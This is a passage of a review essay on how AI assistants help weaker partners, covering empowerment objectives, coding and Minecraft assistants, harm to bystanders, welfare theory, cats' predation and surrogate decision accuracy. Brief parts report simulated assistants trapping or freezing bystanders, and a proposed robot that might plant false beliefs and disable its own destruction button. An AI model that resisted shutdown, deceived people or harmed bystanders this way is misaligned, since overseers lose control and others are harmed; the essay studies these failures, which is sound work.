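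Narayanan and colleagues also simulated an assistant that could step in repeatedly. For players rated 800, moves chosen for a human follow-up were better than Stockfish's until the assistant was making about half the moves. For players rated 2400, Stockfish's moves became better once the assistant was making about 5% of them. This makes sense, since a person's weaknesses matter less as the assistant takes over more of the game. But an assistant can therefore improve the result either by adapting to its partner or by leaving the partner less to do, and a designer who looks only at the result has no reason to prefer adapting.

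*Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) found that the lines strong engines recommend are often beyond what most players can follow. In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024), people played a dozen games of Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and conquest, with advice from Cicero, an AI system that plays it at a superhuman level. Cicero suggested moves and messages to other players, taking into account what the player intended. The advice helped novices compete with experienced players and sometimes outperform them. Players could benefit from reading the advice even when they didn't follow it, which suggests that some were learning from it.

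### Helping without inferring a goal

Both partners in a chess team want to win. Outside games, an assistant rarely knows its partner's goal so exactly, and the goal is hard to work out, as earlier sections described. Some researchers have tried to avoid this problem by building assistants that increase what the partner can do and let the partner choose the goal.

They measure this with *empowerment*, the mutual information between an agent's actions and later states of the world. Mutual information is how much easier it becomes to predict one thing after learning another. If $A$ is the agent's action and $S$ is a later state, it is

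$$I(A;S) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{P(S \mid A)}{P(S)}\right]$$

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes two agents locked in separate rooms, only one of whom has a key. Suppose each room has four places to stand, and the agent with the key can also reach four places outside. Each agent chooses among its reachable places equally often and always gets there. An observer has a one in four chance of guessing where the agent without the key will end up, but is certain after seeing what it does. The observer therefore gains $\log_2 4$, or 2 bits, of information, and this is the agent's empowerment. For the agent with the key, it is $\log_2 8$, or 3 bits. An assistant could raise the empowerment of the agent without a key by slipping one under the door, without knowing where that agent would like to go.

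The original definition of empowerment, from 2005, measures the most influence someone could have over later states under any way of choosing actions, so a key counts even if its owner never uses it. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) instead uses *effective empowerment*, which is calculated from how the partner actually behaves. The assistant learns to predict later states in two ways, once with the partner's latest action as an input and once without it. If including the action makes the prediction much better, the action made a difference. The assistant's reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the first predicted probability to the second, and it learns by trial and error to keep this reward high over time.

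The first test of the new method used a gridworld, a simple world of squares, where a simulated human had to reach a goal square and the assistant could push blocks out of the way. The test compared it with AvE, an older method that estimates empowerment by trying random sequences of moves and seeing how widely the results vary. With two blocks, the new method did as well as AvE, though it learned more slowly. With five, seven or ten blocks, it did much better, and AvE did worse than an assistant that moved at random.

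The second test used Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. The simulated human was a program trained to imitate people's play. The table gives the average reward in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
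| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new assistant beat the random one by between 21% and 40%, which is good evidence that an assistant can help without being told the goal. It is much weaker evidence that this works better than inferring the goal, because the version of reward inference used for comparison did no better than the random assistant in two kitchens and far worse in the third.

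In one game, the assistant waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another onion to it, although a different pot was nearly full. An assistant given the goal of making soup might have finished the nearly full pot first. This one helped fill the pot its partner had chosen because that gave the partner's action more effect. It would presumably have done the same for a partner with a worse plan.

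### When more options don't help

Empowerment measures a being's influence over what happens to it, and a being with a great deal of influence can still fare badly. If an assistant opens a stair gate for a toddler, the toddler gains empowerment because it can reach more places, but no sensible parent would call this help. Empowerment also doesn't measure pleasure or satisfied desires, which are what two of the three theories of welfare count. The third, objective list theory, might count freedom, but it would count other things too.

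Having more options can also be a burden. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025), 21 people played hand and brain with an AI partner of intermediate strength and chose each turn who would name the piece. They let the AI name it on 609 of 1,167 moves. Several said they did this when they had many possible moves or little time, and one said "there's too many choices". An assistant that always tried to increase their options would not have let them hand over the choice. But the players rated their trust in the AI at only 3 out of 6, and one became convinced that it was playing badly on purpose. They were probably willing to let the AI choose partly because they could take the choice back on a later turn.

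Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, give an example in which the original measure goes badly wrong. A person has four possible goals and three turns, and a robot can connect either the controls that lead to those goals or a board of seven switches that do nothing useful. With the switches, the person can flip one or none on each turn, which gives $8^3 = 512$ possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. With the useful controls, the person can reach one of the four goals on any of the three turns, or reach none, which gives 13 histories, or 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised empowerment would therefore connect the switches, leaving the person unable to reach any of their goals.

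Their paper also considers a measure of how much an observer could learn about the person's goal from what happens. This measure is no better, because it stays the same if someone scrambles the controls. If someone swapped the two buttons in a lift, an observer could still tell which floor each passenger wanted, because the lift would always go to the other one. In the paper's version, the person succeeds 90% of the time with working controls and never with scrambled ones, but the measure is 0.9 bits in both cases. Adults would soon learn to press the wrong button, but a weaker party might not.

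One reply is that an assistant can calculate empowerment from how its partner actually behaves, as Myers and colleagues do. Options that nobody uses then add nothing. This solves the switchboard problem, because a person who cared only about the four goals would leave the switches alone, and it also excludes chess moves that a weak player could never follow up. But the toddler will go straight to the stairs, so the stairs still add to the score. If the assistant looks far enough ahead, a serious fall will lower the score, since an injured toddler can do less afterwards, but a very painful fall that heals within days will hardly affect it.

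Using actual behaviour creates new problems. People may work in a building for thirty years without using the fire exit, so an assistant that had seen only ordinary days would not count it among their options. A person who eats porridge every morning has zero effective empowerment over breakfast, because an observer who already knows the habit learns nothing from watching. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note more generally that people who pursue a goal well tend to become predictable, while maximising this information requires randomness.

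Myers and colleagues do prove a link between effective empowerment and getting what one wants. If $\mathcal{E}$ is the partner's effective empowerment, $J$ is the reward it gets on average over all the goals it might have, and $\beta$ is its reliability in the Boltzmann model, then for an assistant that looks far enough ahead

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\, J$$

High effective empowerment therefore guarantees at least a certain average reward. But the proof assumes that the partner's possible goals are spread evenly over every state of the world, so the partner is as likely to want a state in which it has a broken arm as any other state. The assistant then doesn't have to infer a goal, but this is a strong assumption about what the partner wants. Myers and colleagues also acknowledge that empowerment can conflict with a real goal. For example, having a child leaves a couple with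 fewer choices about where to go on holiday, but a couple who want a child would not want an assistant to discourage them for that reason.

Empowerment is still a somewhat useful measure despite these objections. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 50,000 random situations in which every outcome was something the person might want. They ranked the situations once by empowerment and once by how reliably the person could reach each possible goal. The correlation they report implies that the two rankings put a pair of situations in the same order about 79% of the time. Empowerment is therefore a fair guide where nearly everything a being can do is something it might reasonably want to do. That is largely true of a kitchen in a video game, but not of a house with a toddler in it. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes replacing empowerment with the ability to reach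 a wide range of possible goals.

### Stopping where a decision begins

Programmers who use AI often accept a long suggestion and then have to fix the part where the AI guessed their intention wrongly. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (October 2025), Ellis, Myers and colleagues proposed that the assistant should write only what is obvious and stop when the programmer has a real decision to make. They reason that people have low empowerment while typing predictable text, because their actions carry little information about what will happen next. If the assistant types that text for them, they reach the next real choice sooner.

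To train the assistant, the researchers took finished programs and cut each one off at a random point. A language model then estimated how likely each possible continuation was, and they kept the longest one whose total probability was above a threshold:

$$i^* = \max\left\{\, i : \hat\pi(\text{next } i \text{ tokens} \mid \text{text so far}) > 2^{-\eta} \right\}$$

Tokens are the short pieces of text that language models work with, $\hat\pi$ is the model's estimate, and $\eta$ sets the threshold. They trained the assistant to write that much and stop. Suppose the model is 90% sure of each token. In the simulations, $\eta$ was 0.32, which put the threshold at about 80%, so the assistant would learn to stop after two tokens. In the test with people, $\eta$ was 4, which put the threshold at about 6%, so it would learn to stop after 26.

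In that test, eighteen people each worked on a programming problem for 15 minutes with this assistant and 15 minutes with an untrained version whose suggestions were limited to 20 tokens. Neither they nor the researchers knew which version was which.

| | Trained to stop at decisions | Untrained, up to 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Users who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per user | about 208 | about 333 |
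| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The preference is unlikely to be chance ($p = 0.015$). But the assistant users preferred did less of their work. They accepted only about 17 of its suggestions, compared with about 21 from the other assistant, and the 17 were probably shorter. Users may have liked the stops at decision points, or just fewer and shorter interruptions. The test can't separate these explanations because the untrained assistant wasn't equally brief.

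The simulations compared the new assistants with a wider range of alternatives, including assistants limited to 10 tokens and assistants trained on continuations of a fixed or random length. A language model called Gemma played the programmer on 554 competition problems. Its success rate was on average 192% higher (almost triple) with the new assistants than with one trained to imitate programs in the ordinary way. Gemma also wrote the training programs, so the assistants had learned from their partner's code, but they still beat the alternatives when a different model played the programmer.

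The assistants in these simulations were smaller models than the one they helped. The results are therefore evidence that a less capable assistant can help a more capable partner by staying out of its way, but it is unclear how well the method would work for an assistant that is more capable than its partner. A much more capable assistant could predict far more of what its partner was about to do. A parent can often predict which cup a three-year-old will choose, but the child may still care about choosing it. If an assistant did everything it could predict, it would leave people fewer decisions as it improved.

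Predictable actions can also be mistakes. Ellis and colleagues didn't remove incorrect programs from the training data, so a common programming error would count as obvious text to complete. Similarly, the dog predictably refuses to enter the clinic, so an assistant trained this way on the dog's behaviour would learn to take it home.

### Assistants that do infer the goal

Reward inference has also improved since the Overcooked comparison. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to play an assistance game in a version of Minecraft, where players build with blocks. The hidden goal is a house, and there are more than $10^{400}$ possible structures, whereas most earlier assistance games had around ten possible goals or fewer.

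A standard learning method, tried first, failed because the assistant's early guesses were usually wrong and lost it points, so it learned to build almost nothing. In AssistanceZero, one part of the network predicts which block belongs in each place and another predicts what the human will do next. It uses both predictions to plan ahead, much as AlphaZero does in chess. With a simulated human, it built about 26% of the house and cut the number of blocks the human had to place or break from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper cut that number only to 241.

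The assistant also worked with real people, who rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human helper. They particularly liked how it learned from corrections. If it built a wall too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it would remove the others. An assistant that only tried to increase the person's influence would have no particular reason to do this, since its goal doesn't include building the wall to the right height.

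Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight simulated humans for training the assistant. The one closest to the Boltzmann model was the worst at predicting what real players did, and it built houses much faster than they could. The best one combined imitation of real players with some planning. This supports the conclusion from the formal models that an assistant needs a realistic account of its partner's mistakes, and it is encouraging that recordings of only five people were enough to produce a useful one.

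However, the assistant had learned a lot about the goal from training on a collection of houses, such as that walls usually go all the way round and roofs go on top. This is largely why it could infer the rest of a house from a few blocks. The goal is even clearer in chess and Diplomacy, because the rules define winning. Those two games were the only tasks at which the machine was far better than any person, and nobody had to work out what the weaker partner wanted in them.

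Because the researchers set the goals, they could score every assistant exactly and run thousands of trials, more than any infant or animal could complete. They could also swap one partner for another and compare the results, which is how Hamade and colleagues distinguished helping from trapping. But the researchers scored the assistants only against the goals they had set. In Minecraft, the assistant gained a point for each block that matched the plan and lost one for each that didn't, so if someone had changed their mind about the windows halfway through, helping them would have lowered its score.

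## When helping the weaker party harms others

Nobody else lived in the Minecraft world, so the assistant's walls could not block a neighbour's view. Outside games, help usually affects other people or animals too.

Sometimes the weaker party wants something harmful. A dog with an infected tooth may want to bite the vet, and helping it do so would hurt the vet. Other wants become harmful only when a powerful assistant acts on them. A dog that chases squirrels almost never catches one, but an owner who could catch them on its behalf would soon leave none in the park. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* gives an office example, in which an AI assistant keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms and the best times for a manager. The manager wants nothing unusual, but the assistant is so good at getting rooms that colleagues find it harder to arrange their own work.

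An assistant can see that the wish to bite is dangerous by examining the wish, but it has to examine its own plan to notice the problem with the meeting rooms. Philosophers and economists have written mostly about harmful wants, and some of their proposals don't apply to harmless wants that an assistant pursues too well.

### Which wants should count

One answer is to count every want, however nasty, and weigh it against the others. The utilitarian philosopher R. M. Hare defended this view, and *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) sets out the case against it. Bernard Williams imagined a large majority so prejudiced against a small minority that they strongly dislike even knowing it is there. If every want counts, the sum may favour removing the minority. Amartya Sen compared taxing a rich man to benefit a poor man with letting the poor man torture the rich man. If the gains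 and losses are the same in both cases, anyone who looks only at the totals has to rate the two equally.

Hare replied that such cases are fantasies, because no real Nazi wanted to be rid of Jews intensely enough to outweigh the suffering it would cause, and that ordinary moral intuitions aren't designed for imaginary people who do. Chang answers that no one's desire needs to be that intense if enough people share it. Suppose that driving out one person costs that person 10,000 units of welfare and gives each hostile neighbour one unit. Total welfare is then higher if the person is driven out, once there are more than 10,000 hostile neighbours. This is the strongest objection to counting everything, and it is stronger still for a very capable assistant, which could serve millions of people at once and so might meet cases that Hare could reasonably dismiss.

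The economist John Harsanyi, also a utilitarian, would have left out sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He thought that people's duty to help one another comes from general goodwill, which can't oblige anyone to help one person hurt another out of spite. He would still have counted spiteful people's other preferences. Excluding such motives deals with Williams's majority and Sen's torturer.

However, Harsanyi's test is based on motives, and people often cause harm without bad ones. The manager bears no grudge against the colleagues who can't find a room. Chang describes a white man who is pleased when black people succeed but more pleased when other white people do. He wishes nobody ill, yet if enough people felt as he does, adding up their wants would steer jobs and university places towards white people. Harsanyi kept altruistic wants of this general sort in his sum, since most people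 care more about their family and friends than about strangers.

Goodin (2010), in *Laundering preferences*, proposes a broader way to exclude some wants from a decision. Rights usually rule out certain outcomes at the end of a decision, whatever people want. Goodin would also use what he calls input filters, which remove some wants before anyone adds them up. He looks for reasons to do this in people's own preferences. For example, a smoker may wish not to want cigarettes, and people may give up their wish to interfere with their neighbours if the neighbours do the same.

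Ronald Dworkin made a similar proposal, which was to ignore people's preferences about what others should get, because he thought counting them would give some people too much influence. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that ignoring them would undercount the people who hold them. Chang points out that one of Dworkin's arguments would exclude every preference based on a non-utilitarian political theory, even if the theory is at least as egalitarian as utilitarianism. An AI that excluded preferences about what others should get would ignore much of what people vote for.

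The problem is worse when the party being helped is weaker. A dog has no opinion about which of its wants it would rather not have, and it can't agree to stop chasing squirrels in exchange for something else, so any filtering of its wants is up to its owner. If an AI had to filter people's wants about things they didn't understand, it would likewise be deciding for them.

Asking bystanders whether they accept the harm can sometimes settle the matter, though this won't work for the squirrels, which can't consent. Sen showed that a right can produce an outcome that everyone, including the right's holder, would prefer to avoid. Chang proposes letting people waive their rights, so that a rule of fairness applies only when someone it protects wants to invoke it. For example, a vet may accept the risk of a bite as part of the job, and the manager's colleagues might not mind losing a room on Fridays.

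### Limits set by society

Korinek and Balwit would let an AI system serve its user within limits set by society. Their distinction between direct and social alignment, introduced in the first section, depends on what economists call *externalities*, which are effects on people who haven't agreed to them and aren't compensated. In one of their examples, a developer builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network. The system succeeds but also makes politics more polarised, and the developer leaves it unchanged after finding out. It is directly aligned because it does what the developer wants, but socially misaligned because of its effect on politics.

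A socially aligned system considers how its actions affect others, but it need not avoid every harm. If a company wins customers from a rival by improving its product, the rival is worse off, but most societies allow this because consumers benefit. This approach can handle the case of the manager's assistant because it considers how actions affect people as well as what people want.

The difficulty is to find out what society wants. Suppose that three neighbours are voting on a rule for cats:

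| Neighbour | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Indoors only | Out by day | Free to roam |
| Ben | Out by day | Free to roam | Indoors only |
| Cem | Free to roam | Indoors only | Out by day |

Two of the three prefer keeping cats indoors to letting them out by day, two prefer letting them out by day to letting them roam, and two prefer letting them roam to keeping them indoors. Whichever rule they choose, a majority would prefer another. Condorcet noticed this problem in 1785, and Kenneth Arrow later proved that every method of combining people's rankings has some problem of this general sort, unless one person decides everything. Korinek and Balwit therefore ask AI systems to respect only the rankings on which nearly everyone agrees, such as that saving lives is good. Societies often write these down as rights, but they leave the system with no instruction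 to follow where people disagree.

The strongest objection is that these limits protect only those whom society wants to protect. If nearly everyone despised a small minority, nearly everyone might agree to harm it. Animals are in a similar position because they have no vote. Gabriel suggests it might be wise to base the limits on the objective interests of sentient beings or on basic rights, neither of which depends on popularity. But he warns that it may be hard to guarantee that a system trained to maximise a score will respect rights.

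An assistant that puts society before its user can also do harm by misjudging what society wants. Korinek and Balwit point out that a perfect altruist would solve the social alignment problem, but a supposed altruist who misread society's preferences, or missed a change in them, would become a dictator. They see this as a significant risk wherever people have no democratic way to correct the mistake. The risk presumably grows with the capability gap, because a more capable assistant is harder to correct.

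### Predators and prey

A Eurasian lynx living mainly on roe deer kills roughly one a week. An assistant couldn't give every animal in the forest what it wants, because the lynx wants to eat and the deer want to stay alive. Harsanyi's test, which excludes malicious preferences, doesn't resolve this conflict because the lynx bears the deer no malice.

Philosophers disagree about whether someone with enough power should stop predators from killing other animals. In *The Meat Eaters* (2010), Jeff McMahan argued that suffering is bad for an animal whatever causes it. If people could end predation without causing more harm than they prevented, he thought, they would have a reason to do it, even if some predatory species disappeared. He stressed that nobody could do this safely at the time. In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka compared communities of wild animals to sovereign nations,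 which outsiders may help in limited ways but shouldn't take over. They thought that policing every predator would destroy the animals' independence.

The most common practical objection to McMahan is that people understand ecosystems too poorly to intervene. Without the lynx, the deer might multiply, strip the young trees and starve, which would also harm birds that nest in the undergrowth. This is a strong reason for people to leave the lynx alone, but a much weaker one for an assistant that could predict the effects and control the deer's fertility. Such an assistant would still have to decide whether preventing the deer's suffering matters more than leaving the forest free of outside control.

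The assistant might try to avoid choosing between the lynx and the deer by feeding the lynx. If the meat came from farms, other animals would die instead. If the assistant grew the meat from cells, no animal would have to die, but the lynx might still want to hunt. The assistant would then have to weigh the lynx's frustration against a deer's death, using welfare ranges that researchers can estimate only very roughly.

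### The cat at the back door

Pet cats are an easier case because their owners already feed them, but they still kill many wild animals. Loss, Will and Marra (2013), in *The impact of free-ranging domestic cats on wildlife of the United States*, estimated that cats there kill between 1.3 and 4 billion birds and between 6.3 and 22.3 billion mammals a year, and that cats without owners do most of the killing. In Britain, Woods, McDonald and Harris (2003) asked owners to record what their cats brought in and estimated that the country's 9 million cats brought home about 92 million animals in five months, including 27 million birds. These figures don't show how far cats reduce wild populations, since some of the animals would have died anyway, but the cats still harmed the individual animals they caught.

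Keeping a cat indoors protects birds from it completely, but many cats want to go out, and the hedonist argument supports letting them roam. *Provision of High Meat Content Food and Object Play Reduce Predation of Wild Animals by Domestic Cats* (Cecchetti, Crowley and colleagues, 2021) reports a 12-week trial of alternatives, with 355 cats in 219 households in south-west England. Some owners switched their cats to a grain-free food rich in meat, some played with them for five to ten minutes a day, and others tried a puzzle feeder, a bell or a brightly coloured collar cover. A control group changed nothing.

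| Change | Effect on prey brought home |
|---|---|
| Meat-rich food | down 36% |
| Daily play | down 25% |
| Puzzle feeder | up 33% |
| Collar cover | birds down 42%, no clear effect on mammals |
| Bell | no clear effect |

The collar cover warns birds, so the cat presumably wants to hunt as much as before but fails more often. The food and the play seem to reduce the cat's desire to hunt. Cecchetti and colleagues suggested that some cat foods may lack nutrients that cats then seek in wild prey, though the trial didn't identify which nutrients. If they are right, cats hunt partly to meet a nutritional need that owners can meet by changing their food, which benefits the cat, the owner and the birds.

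An assistant can apply this to other harmful wants by asking what purpose the want serves. A toddler who hits another child may want the toy or may want attention, and a parent can often supply either without anyone getting hit. But the assistant has to test its guess. Owners who relied on a puzzle feeder, which makes a cat work for its food, as a substitute for hunting would have made things worse, even though the idea sounds sensible.

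The approach also has limits. Owners in the trial could count only the animals their cats brought home, and a camera study in the American state of Georgia found that cats brought home only about a quarter of their catch. The cats on the better food still brought home nearly two thirds as many animals as before. Richer food also contains more meat, so some of the harm may have moved from wild mice to farmed chickens. The approach doesn't reach wild predators such as the lynx, which people don't feed. And some wants have no harmless substitute. Someone who wants a rival to suffer, for example, may accept nothing less.

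### When helping one person costs another

Harmless goals are easier to study in a simulation, where researchers can assign them to everyone and see who ends up worse off. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, which Claire Yang and colleagues first posted in November 2025, does this in a five-by-five grid. A simulated user and bystander each score a point for reaching a goal square, then get a new goal elsewhere. Boxes block their way. An assistant learns to help the user and gets no reward or penalty for what happens to the bystander.

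The researchers measured the bystander's empowerment, meaning how much its actions influence what happens next. They added this up over a whole run, giving later steps slightly less weight, and called the total $J_B$. They then compared the trained assistant with one that acts at random in the same world:

$$D_B = J_B(\text{random assistant}) - J_B(\text{trained assistant})$$

If $D_B$ is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander, meaning that the bystander has less influence than it would have had with a different assistant. The bystander may lose influence even if every square stays reachable, for example if it ends up in the same place whatever it does.

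They also proved a condition under which the bystander must lose. Call a move a trade-off if it increases the user's empowerment and reduces the bystander's by at least $\delta_B$, counting effects on the future. Let $\eta$ be how many more such moves the trained assistant makes than the random one, with later moves counting for less, and let $\epsilon$ be the most that the bystander could gain from everything else the trained assistant does differently. The bystander loses overall if

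$$\eta\, \delta_B > \epsilon$$

Suppose the assistant makes ten extra trade-offs that each leave the bystander at least 0.3 bits worse off, and the rest of its behaviour leaves the bystander at most 2 bits better off. Overall, the bystander ends up at least 1 bit worse off. This is little more than arithmetic, but it shows why it matters how often an assistant takes opportunities to help one party by harming another. Even many such opportunities may do no harm if the assistant doesn't take them.

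To see how often assistants take actions that harm a bystander, the researchers generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. They trained each kind once to maximise the user's empowerment and once to help the user reach an inferred goal. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
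|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three turns | 27% | 96% |

The lowest and highest figures come from assistants with identical abilities, so power alone doesn't determine the harm. The researchers suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's progress, and that freezing the bystander removed the noise. The empowerment-maximising assistant assumed the bystander would move at random when it calculated the user's prospects, so it had less reason to freeze the bystander. This protection was a lucky side effect of how the researchers did the calculation, and another designer could easily lose it.

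The assistants harmed the bystander in several ways. One assistant, which could push boxes but not pull them, pushed some towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal square for the rest of the run. Another arranged boxes to leave a narrow gap and stood in it. In one layout, the bystander began trapped in a corner. The assistant could have freed it by moving one box but never did, because the user never needed to go there.

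The measure has a weakness in the corner case. It counts a loss even though the trained assistant left the bystander as it found it, because a random assistant would sometimes move the box by accident. Whether this is a harm depends on whether an assistant owes bystanders any help, and the measure can't settle that. The random assistant can presumably also freeze the bystander now and then, which makes the comparison in the last row more lenient. The percentages don't estimate how often real assistants would harm anyone, because the program that generated the layouts was designed to put boxes around the user.

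One remedy is to include the bystander's empowerment in the assistant's objective. A test of this used a separate set of 110 layouts, in which players had to fetch a key before entering the goal. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. One that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander earned more points, but the user earned significantly fewer, so someone who had paid for the assistant might well object.

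An equal sum is only one possible weighting, and the researchers found no obvious way to choose a better one. With more bystanders, the assistant would need to know what each of them could do. Unlike a person, the simulated bystander never learned to avoid the assistant or push back.

### A score that protects those with the least power

Adding up empowerment has the same flaw as adding up wants, because a large enough gain for one party can outweigh any loss to another. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham, August 2026) replaces the sum with a score that gives more weight to people with little power.

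For each person $h$ and each possible goal $g$, let $C_h^g$ be the probability that the person would attain the goal, reduced a little for every step of delay. The person's individual power is

$$I_h = \log_2 \sum_g \left(C_h^g\right)^{\zeta}$$

Someone who can certainly and immediately attain any of four goals has $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits of power. The parameter $\zeta$ is greater than 1 so that reliable options count for more. At $\zeta = 2$, which Heitzig and Potham favour, four goals that the person would attain half the time add up to $4 \times 0.5^2 = 1$, the same as one certain goal. An assistant therefore gains little by offering people many goals they would probably fail to attain.

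The score for everyone together is

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

where $\xi$ sets how strongly the score penalises inequality. At $\xi = 1$, each person adds one divided by their number of attainable goals to the sum, and a smaller sum means a higher score. Suppose that a user and a bystander can each attain four goals, and the assistant has thought of a way to give the user eight that would leave the bystander with two.

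| | User | Bystander | Total bits | Aggregate power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4 goals (2 bits) | 4 goals (2 bits) | 4 | $-\log_2(\tfrac14 + \tfrac14) = 1$ |
| After | 8 goals (3 bits) | 2 goals (1 bit) | 4 | $-\log_2(\tfrac18 + \tfrac12) \approx 0.68$ |

An assistant that maximised total bits would be indifferent between helping and refusing, while one that maximised $P$ would refuse. It would refuse even if the user stood to gain a million goals, because the bystander's term in the sum would be one half, which is already as large as the whole sum was before. If the bystander would drop only from four goals to three, though, the assistant would help as long as the user ended up with more than six.

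Heitzig and Potham's robot chooses each action with a probability that rises with the action's long-term score, much as people choose in the Boltzmann model. They don't want it to maximise the score completely, because the score is bound to miss something about power. If the two situations in the table were all that mattered, harmful help would be $0.8^{\beta}$ times as likely as refusal, where $\beta$ is how strictly the robot follows the score. At $\beta = 1$ the robot would still give the harmful help 44% of the time, and at $\beta = 20$ about 1% of the time. A bystander would want a high $\beta$, but the robot would then also exploit any error in the score more thoroughly.

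The protection can also fail when enough other people gain. Suppose that everyone has two attainable goals, and a plan would leave one person with only one. Heitzig and Potham prove that gains to as many as $2^{\xi} - 1$ other people can't make up for this, however large those gains are. That limit is one person at $\xi = 1$ and 1,023 people at $\xi = 10$. Beyond it, large enough gains to the others can outweigh the loss. Williams's majority could therefore still win, but it would need to be bigger and to gain real options instead of satisfaction from someone's absence.

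The score has an advantage when people want to harm others, because the robot doesn't have to judge anyone's motives. Heitzig and Potham expect the robot to be especially reluctant to give people the means to harm others, since a victim would lose power, though they haven't analysed this formally. But a person's welfare can suffer without any loss of power. Someone who enjoys insulting a neighbour may ruin the neighbour's evening without removing any of the neighbour's options. The paper also describes behaviour that many people would dislike. The robot might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them coordinate. Under most parameter settings, it would also disable a button that permanently destroyed it, though it would usually leave a pause button working.

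All this assumes that the robot has a good model of the world, including how people would act for each goal they might have, though it doesn't need to know which goals they actually have. Someone must still supply the list of possible goals. Every goal on it counts equally, so the toddler at the stair gate is as much of a problem for this score as for empowerment.

The score covers only humans, and extending it to animals would produce strange results. At $\xi = 1$, a mussel that could attain one goal would add 1 to the sum, while a person with 1,000 attainable goals would add 0.001. The robot would slightly favour a plan that gave the mussel a second attainable goal and cut the person's from 1,000 to two. A designer could avoid this by giving species different weights, but would then have to decide how much a mussel's options matter.

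Heitzig and Potham analyse simple imagined situations and report no experiments. They leave it to later work to estimate the score in worlds too large for exact calculation, study how real people fare with such a robot, and have independent critics look for ways it fails. The layouts with keys would be a natural place to begin, since an equal sum of empowerment gave the bystander no significant help in almost half of them.

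## Human surrogates: how accurate they are and what the law asks of them

Researchers gave the users and bystanders in those simulations their goals, but a relative who decides for a hospital patient has to work out what the patient wants. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026), between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital can't make their own decisions when an important one comes up. A surrogate, usually a partner or close relative, then decides for them and is generally supposed to choose as they would have (substituted judgement). Researchers can ask a person whether a guess about their wishes was right, which an owner can never ask a dog.

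### Guessing a relative's wishes

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains that researchers can't ask unconscious patients what they would want, so they ask people who can still make their own decisions to imagine having lost that ability. In one scenario, the person imagines being in a coma after a major stroke and needing a machine to breathe. The person says whether they would want treatment, and their surrogate separately predicts their answer.

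*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) combined 16 studies in which surrogates predicted patients' treatment choices, covering 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 predictions. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. Those whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't help. Over 90% of the scenarios involved treatment to save or sustain life, so a mistake would usually have meant treating someone who wanted to be left to die, or letting someone die who wanted treatment.

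Findings differ on whether discussion helps. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 34 articles and found agreement between 33% and 100%, with a median of 71%. In Sulmasy's 1998 study of 300 pairs, the odds of a correct prediction were almost twice as high if the patient had talked about end-of-life care in detail. In Moorman's 2008 study of 2,750 pairs, surrogates were less often unsure when the patient had discussed their wishes with someone, but they were wrong just as often. Talking may not be enough because two people can agree about "dementia" while picturing very different things, as a tiny experiment by Volandes suggests. Among surrogates who only heard a description of advanced dementia, a third predicted the patient's wishes correctly, while all of those who watched a video of a patient did. With only 14 pairs, this could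 easily be luck.

*I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) compared what 667 Swiss adults aged 50 or over thought would matter to their partners at the end of life with what the partners themselves had said. More than 80% felt they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. When they rated how important 11 things, such as being free of pain, would be to their partner, they chose the exact answer for an average of 5.1. They correctly judged whether something was important to their partner at all for an average of 8.6 of the 11.

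These percentages can make surrogates look more perceptive than they are, because most people want the same things. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* asked 200 pairs whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. The surrogates were right 96% of the time. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who answered yes every time would have beaten them. Only five patients would have refused it, and the surrogates identified one of the five. Statisticians correct for this with a measure called kappa:

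$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

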